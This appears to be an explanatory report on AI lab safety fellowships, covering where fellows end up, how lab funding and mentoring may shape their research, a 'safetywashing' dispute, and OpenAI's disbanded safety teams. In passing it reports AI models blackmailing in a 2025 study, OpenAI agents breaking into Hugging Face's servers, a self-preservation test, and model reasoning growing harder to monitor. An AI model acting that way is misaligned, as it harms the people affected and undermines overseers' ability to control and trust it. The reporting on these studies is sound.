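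The opposing view is that labs use fellowships to draw talent away from universities, governments and nonprofits. One MATS alumnus said in the 2024 survey that they were about to join Anthropic's model organisms team and would "pause my PhD for the foreseeable future". Safety research gained a full-time worker at a university's expense, at least temporarily. Few universities or governments can match research salaries that start above $300,000.

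This is part of a larger shift of AI talent toward top technology firms between 2005 and 2020, which Miserocchi and colleagues found in a study of 150,000 computer science researchers. Publishing at an AI conference predicted a move to one of those firms more strongly than a move to academia. A lab fellowship gives people both a publication and a contact at such a firm, so it is reasonable to expect that fellowships also lead people to these firms. But the study ends in 2020 and isn't about fellowships, and searches found no comparable research on moves to governments or nonprofits.

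In 2023, Kidd's *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* responded to the criticism that training programs produce more researchers than there are jobs, and that some of them end up advancing capabilities. In the 2024 survey data, MATS found three alumni in capabilities work, including two at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Two of the three answered too late for the main statistics. Including them, the share would be 3 in 74, or about 4%.

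That is a small number, but it covers only about half the members of the early cohorts. Anthropic's figure of over 35% counts people who joined to work on safety. The company hasn't published how many of them later moved to other teams.

No program publishes information on where its fellows would have worked otherwise, so it's unclear whether the labs are taking researchers away from other institutions. Independent programs seem to send people to a wider range of employers. Constellation lists Astra alumni at Redwood Research and METR, at three labs, and at government institutes in the United States and Britain. It also helps fellows find jobs, and it expects many of them to join the organizations that provide Astra's mentors. The main mentors in Anthropic's program all work for Anthropic, so it's unsurprising that so many fellows end up there.

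### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI doesn't promise its fellows a job, an interview or any preference in hiring. Its stated aim of developing "the next generation of talent" doesn't specify where that talent would work. Searches in December 2026 found no report that the company had hired anyone from the cohort, but the program doesn't end until February 5, 2027, and most offers would probably come around then or later.

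OpenAI could still publish a comparison between its fellows and rejected applicants, which none of the 17 programs in Thomas-Walters's audit had done. It presumably still has the applications of the people it narrowly rejected. In late January 2028, eighteen months after its deadline for notifying successful applicants, it could check where both groups are working.

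## How independent is safety research that a lab funds and supervises?

The lab pays a fellow's stipend and supplies the mentor, and a fellow who hopes to work there has a reason not to embarrass it. The research can still be sound, but readers need to know whether fellows can reach and publish conclusions the lab dislikes.

Critics of OpenAI have also asked whether outside fellows are replacing the company's internal safety teams. This is a separate issue from the fellows' independence, because fellows could be free to publish anything and still have no effect on what OpenAI releases.

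### Where a lab can influence the work

The choice of topic probably matters most, because a lab doesn't need to suppress findings from studies it never funds. OpenAI's priority areas are mostly about how models behave and how people misuse them. The list doesn't rule out studying whether competition with Anthropic has shortened OpenAI's safety testing, but a fellow would need a mentor willing to supervise a study of their own employer. OpenAI's researchers do allow some uncomfortable subjects, since they offer MATS fellows projects on AI concentrating power in a few hands.

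Mentors can also influence what a paper says. Anthropic's mentors often appear as co-authors on fellows' papers, and every author normally has to approve the final version. A mentor can soften a sentence or delay a paper without any formal power to do so. If the lab reviews its employees' papers before publication, as many companies do, a fellow may have to wait for its approval because her co-author needs it.

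Limited access to the lab helps keep fellows' research independent. People who use only public models learn few company secrets, so the lab has little reason to censor them. METR saw far more of Anthropic's confidential information and had to accept redactions in return.

However, the lab controls access to its API. OpenAI requires safety researchers in its Researcher Access Program, a separate scheme for API credits, to follow its usage policies, and refers them to a "sharing & publication policy". It hasn't announced whether the publication policy also covers fellows. The program's terms also address safety researchers who have received a warning or lost access, so this evidently happens. A fellow who tests jailbreaks all day could look like an attacker, lose access to her account and need a mentor's help to get it back.

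| | OpenAI | Anthropic Fellows | Astra | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who shapes the topic | Probably fellow and mentor together | Mentors pitch ideas, fellows choose | Depends on the mentor | Depends on the mentor |
| Where mentors work | OpenAI | Mostly Anthropic | Mostly outside the labs | Labs, nonprofits and elsewhere |
| Lab employees as co-authors | No papers yet | Common | Possible with a lab mentor | Possible with a lab mentor |
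| Rules on approval, ownership and confidentiality | Not in the announcement | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Jobs | No promise | Over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic | Many expected to join mentors' organizations | Various employers |

Published rules would help most on approval, ownership and confidentiality. A lab might ask for 30 days' notice before a fellow publishes a new jailbreak, so that it can fix the problem. This is normal practice in computer security, but a right to block the paper would be very different. Ownership also matters, because a lab that owns a fellow's benchmark could refuse to release it even if the fellow were free to write about the results.

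Applicants could ask whether they may publish if their mentor disagrees, how long the company can delay a paper, and whether they must sign anything that limits criticism. The last question is reasonable because both OpenAI and Anthropic used non-disparagement clauses in agreements with departing employees, and backed away from them after public criticism in 2024. It isn't publicly known whether fellows have ever signed anything similar.

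OpenAI has been more open about the evaluators it lets inside the company. In November, it published protocols for them with sections on disclosing conflicts of interest, "cool off periods", publication and resolving disputes. It could presumably publish a shorter version for fellows easily.

The hope of a job at the lab is harder to write rules about, and it doesn't always discourage fellows from reporting problems. A lab's safety team wants people who find problems, so a fellow who shows that Claude behaves badly may improve her chances at Anthropic. The hope of a job is more likely to affect which problems she looks for. She may choose to study flaws in the model that the team can fix, because criticizing the company's release policy could bring her into conflict with its senior managers.

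Independent programs weaken these ties to the labs, but their funders can have ties of their own. Coefficient Giving has funded both Constellation and MATS, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. That is a much weaker tie than a stipend from the lab itself.

### The firing of two potential mentors

Around the beginning of October 2026, within a month of the fellowship's first day, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The reposted application form had listed Korbak and Wang among 16 potential mentors. It isn't public whether either mentored a fellow.

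*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The company denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but didn't give specifics. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. He had been METR's technical contact at the company.

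Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own version in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak tried to follow the rules in place at the time. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang had accidentally clicked on a sensitive email in an executive's inbox, which she could still see because the IT department had not removed her access. According to the letter, she reported it within minutes.

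Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has described a violation without explaining it and the letter is a defense by the people accused. This uncertainty affects fellows because they are outsiders too. A mentor who has just seen colleagues lose their jobs over contact with an outside organization may tell a fellow less, even about things the rules allow. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its employees may work with external safety organizations, and fellows would benefit from the same clarity.

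The letter also expressed a fear that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to stop working with METR. OpenAI instead named METR as one of four embedded assessors in November.

### What other industries show about sponsorship

The best evidence on how sponsors affect research comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh and colleagues for the medical research network Cochrane, compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favorable results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable conclusions.

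For example, if 50 out of 100 independently funded studies had favorable results, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. If 50 of the independent studies had favorable conclusions, 67 of the sponsored ones would.

The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard quality checks, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). So the bias probably comes from things that those checks miss and that are much harder to spot than faked data, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one.

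The effect can be far larger when an industry is under threat. Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking wasn't harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75.

Some of this applies to AI, where a lab also influences the question, the models compared and the wording of the conclusion. The closest match to a drug trial is a study that ranks a sponsor's model against its rivals. Anthropic's models have done well in some of these studies, including Petri's first demonstration and the 2026 test with the failing startup.

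Those results may well be accurate. The researchers developed the startup scenario partly on a Claude model, which made it more likely to expose problems in Claude than in a model they hadn't used. Still, a finding that the sponsor's product came out best warrants the same caution here as it does in medicine.

AI safety research differs from medical research in other ways. Many fellows set out to find faults, so it's unclear what a "favorable" result would be. The work is also much cheaper to check. Repeating a drug trial can take years and cost millions of dollars, while anyone with an API account can rerun a published blackmail scenario in an afternoon if the company still offers the model. AI safety doesn't seem to have an equivalent of the Cochrane review, so nobody knows the size of the bias or even its direction.

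### Results that embarrassed Anthropic

Anthropic's fellows have published results that make the company's models look bad. Claude Opus 4 tied for the highest blackmail rate in the 2025 study, and Claude Mythos Preview often mislabeled transcripts in the 2026 follow-up.

This is good evidence that Anthropic doesn't simply block unflattering papers, though not that it never blocks any. Outsiders see only what came out.

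Bad news about models also isn't always bad for Anthropic. The company presents itself as the lab that takes AI risk seriously, and a frightening result from its own program fits that image. A tougher test would be a paper in which a fellow argues that Anthropic broke its safety policy or released a model too early, but none of the projects the company showcases is like that. The closest example is METR's finding that an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support one of its conclusions, and METR took no payment from the company for that work.

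### The "safetywashing" dispute

In August 2025, an Anthropic researcher recommended the company's fellowship on LessWrong, calling it the main way Anthropic recruits for safety roles. A commenter replied that two papers from the latest round weren't really about safety, and advised applicants to make sure they wouldn't end up on such a project.

The first of the two papers, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, showed that models sometimes do worse when they reason for longer. It included a test related to self-preservation, but the commenter pointed out that most of the paper had nothing to do with safety.

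The criticism of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* was more serious. The paper introduced a way to train models on tasks without correct answers from people, and the commenter thought few research topics would improve capabilities more. The paper used two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and Alpaca, as evidence that the method makes models more truthful, helpful and harmless. The commenter objected that TruthfulQA is mostly a quiz on common misconceptions, and that Alpaca consists mainly of innocent requests, such as designing a sudoku puzzle, so it can't show much about harmlessness.

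A defender of the program accepted part of this criticism. By his count, one project in six wasn't mainly about safety and another was useful for both safety and capabilities, which he considered a good ratio. Because research often changes direction, he didn't want fellows to spend months on an interesting result and then not publish it. He also estimated that capabilities research gets about 30 times as much investment as safety research, so one more capabilities paper makes little difference.

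The critic thought this still amounted to safetywashing, or presenting capabilities research as safety research. The defender answered with two definitions:

- By analogy with greenwashing, a company advertises its safety work for good publicity, and the result is little or no research that reduces serious risks.
- In a 2024 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, a benchmark is safetywashed if people promote it as a safety test but its scores mostly track general ability.

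He argued that the program met neither definition, because at least four of the six projects were aimed at safety, the mentors cared about safety, and the dual-use paper openly described its benefits for capabilities. He agreed that TruthfulQA is safetywashed under the second definition, but not that every paper using it is.

Much of the remaining argument was about whether safetywashing had to be deliberate. The defender thought it did. Another commenter strongly disagreed, comparing the situation to safety research at a tobacco company, where scientists can sincerely believe in work that happens to suit their employer. Because billions of dollars were at stake, he wanted people to be able to raise that possibility without anyone treating it as a personal attack.

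Someone who knew the mentors replied that, unlike tobacco scientists, many of them had worried about AI risk for years before joining a lab. He would have expected somebody to quit and speak out if they were knowingly misleading people. Critics answered that silence is weak evidence when former employees have signed non-disparagement agreements, and that nobody had accused the mentors of conscious deception.

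The thread's most useful idea was a third description of the problem, that research is skewed if its mistakes tend to favor the company that paid for it. This description doesn't require guessing at anyone's motives, and it's roughly what the Cochrane review measured for drugs. Six papers are far too few to measure that skew here.

Anthropic's program now has workstreams that can include openly labeled capabilities projects, so there is less need to call such work safety research. If anything, the commenter's advice to check the project first is more important now.

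### The New Yorker's report and OpenAI's launch

OpenAI announced its fellowship on social media at 12:12 p.m. on April 6, 2026. According to The Next Web, The New Yorker had published a long investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz hours earlier. Farrow drew attention to the timing.

Much of the New Yorker's investigation was about Sam Altman's honesty. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, that amounted to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

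The New Yorker also reported that OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment and AGI-readiness teams. It said that OpenAI, in its US tax filings, had left safety off the list of its most significant activities and removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. In 2023, OpenAI had pledged a fifth of its computing power to superalignment, but the team got about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary.

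The journalists also asked to interview staff who study existential safety, and a company representative told them it was "not, like, a thing". That answer didn't accurately describe the staff's work, since Wang co-led a program on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and Balesni studied misalignment. Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

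OpenAI can't have put the whole fellowship together in the few hours after the article appeared, although the timing made it look like a response. The program already had an outside partner, an application form and a list of potential mentors. Constellation was recruiting for Astra at about the same time, with the same application deadline, start date and end date, so OpenAI and Constellation had probably agreed on the schedule well before April 6.

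OpenAI knew the article was coming because the journalists had contacted the company. It could have brought forward or delayed a finished announcement to get some better news out that day, but there's no public evidence that it did.

### What happened to OpenAI's safety teams

The two closures The New Yorker described both date from 2024. More changes followed, some of them after the fellowship launched:

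| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left |
| October 2024 | The AGI Readiness team closed when its leader, Miles Brundage, left |
| February 2026 | News broke that OpenAI had disbanded the Mission Alignment team |
| July 2026 | OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one leader |
| August 2026 | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, which OpenAI denied |

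The closure of OpenAI's Superalignment team was the biggest loss for long-term safety research. The team was planned to last four years but lasted less than one. Jan Leike, who co-led it, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He later joined Anthropic, which included him on an early list of potential mentors for its fellowship.

Like OpenAI, Google and Meta had spread their safety and responsibility staff among other teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). The companies argued that safety should be part of everyone's work instead of being confined to a separate team. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to get resources and a say in decisions. The shortfall in the superalignment team's computing power suggests that even a dedicated team can fail to get the resources it needs.

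The end of Mission Alignment probably mattered less. The team had only seven employees, and its job was to promote OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. The Next Web calls it the successor to superalignment, although the two teams had different jobs. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that all seven employees moved to other teams and that the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist".

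In July, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) notes that this was the second such merger in less than two years.

Chief Research Officer Mark Chen gave OpenAI's explanation in a memo quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*. He wrote that the company was training models much faster and had shortened its release cycles, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

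That is a sensible reason for safety staff to work closely with the people who train models, but a weaker one for both groups to report to the same person, who may have to choose between a safety concern and a release date. Glaese was already head of alignment, though, so OpenAI gave the teams to someone with a background in safety.

The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks, is partly about wording. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had assigned areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI told The Next Web that it had "not disbanded" the team and that leaders for each area reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that the two sides agree on the arrangement but disagree on whether it still counts as a team.

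By mid-August, OpenAI had also lost Heidecke, Achiam, former safety leader Sandhini Agarwal and head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, who had been there less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Ethics is one of the fellowship's priority areas, so a fellow who chose it would have started about a month after Bakalar left.

### Could fellows replace an internal team?

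Fellows would be a poor replacement for OpenAI's own staff, and OpenAI has never presented them as one. Before OpenAI fired him, Korbak was trying to find out why the reasoning of its Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. A fellow could look for a similar change in open-weight models, but would need OpenAI's training records to explain the change in OpenAI's models.

Fellows also usually work in an advisory role, with no direct authority over releases, according to Campus Technology. An employee who discovers a serious problem the night before a launch can at least raise it with the people making the decision, while a fellow may only be able to email a mentor.

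The resources also differ greatly in size. If OpenAI took 100 fellows and each used the full reported compute budget, the total would be about $7 million. OpenAI spends billions of dollars a year on computing, and a fifth of even $1 billion is $200 million.

Fellows have some advantages over employees. They can test Claude and Gemini alongside GPT, spend five months on a question with no product deadline, and publish results that anyone can check on public models. The October firings suggest that OpenAI's own researchers can get into serious trouble over what they share with outsiders. A fellow who has never seen anything confidential faces much less of that risk, unless her contract, which the public hasn't seen, restricts what she can share.
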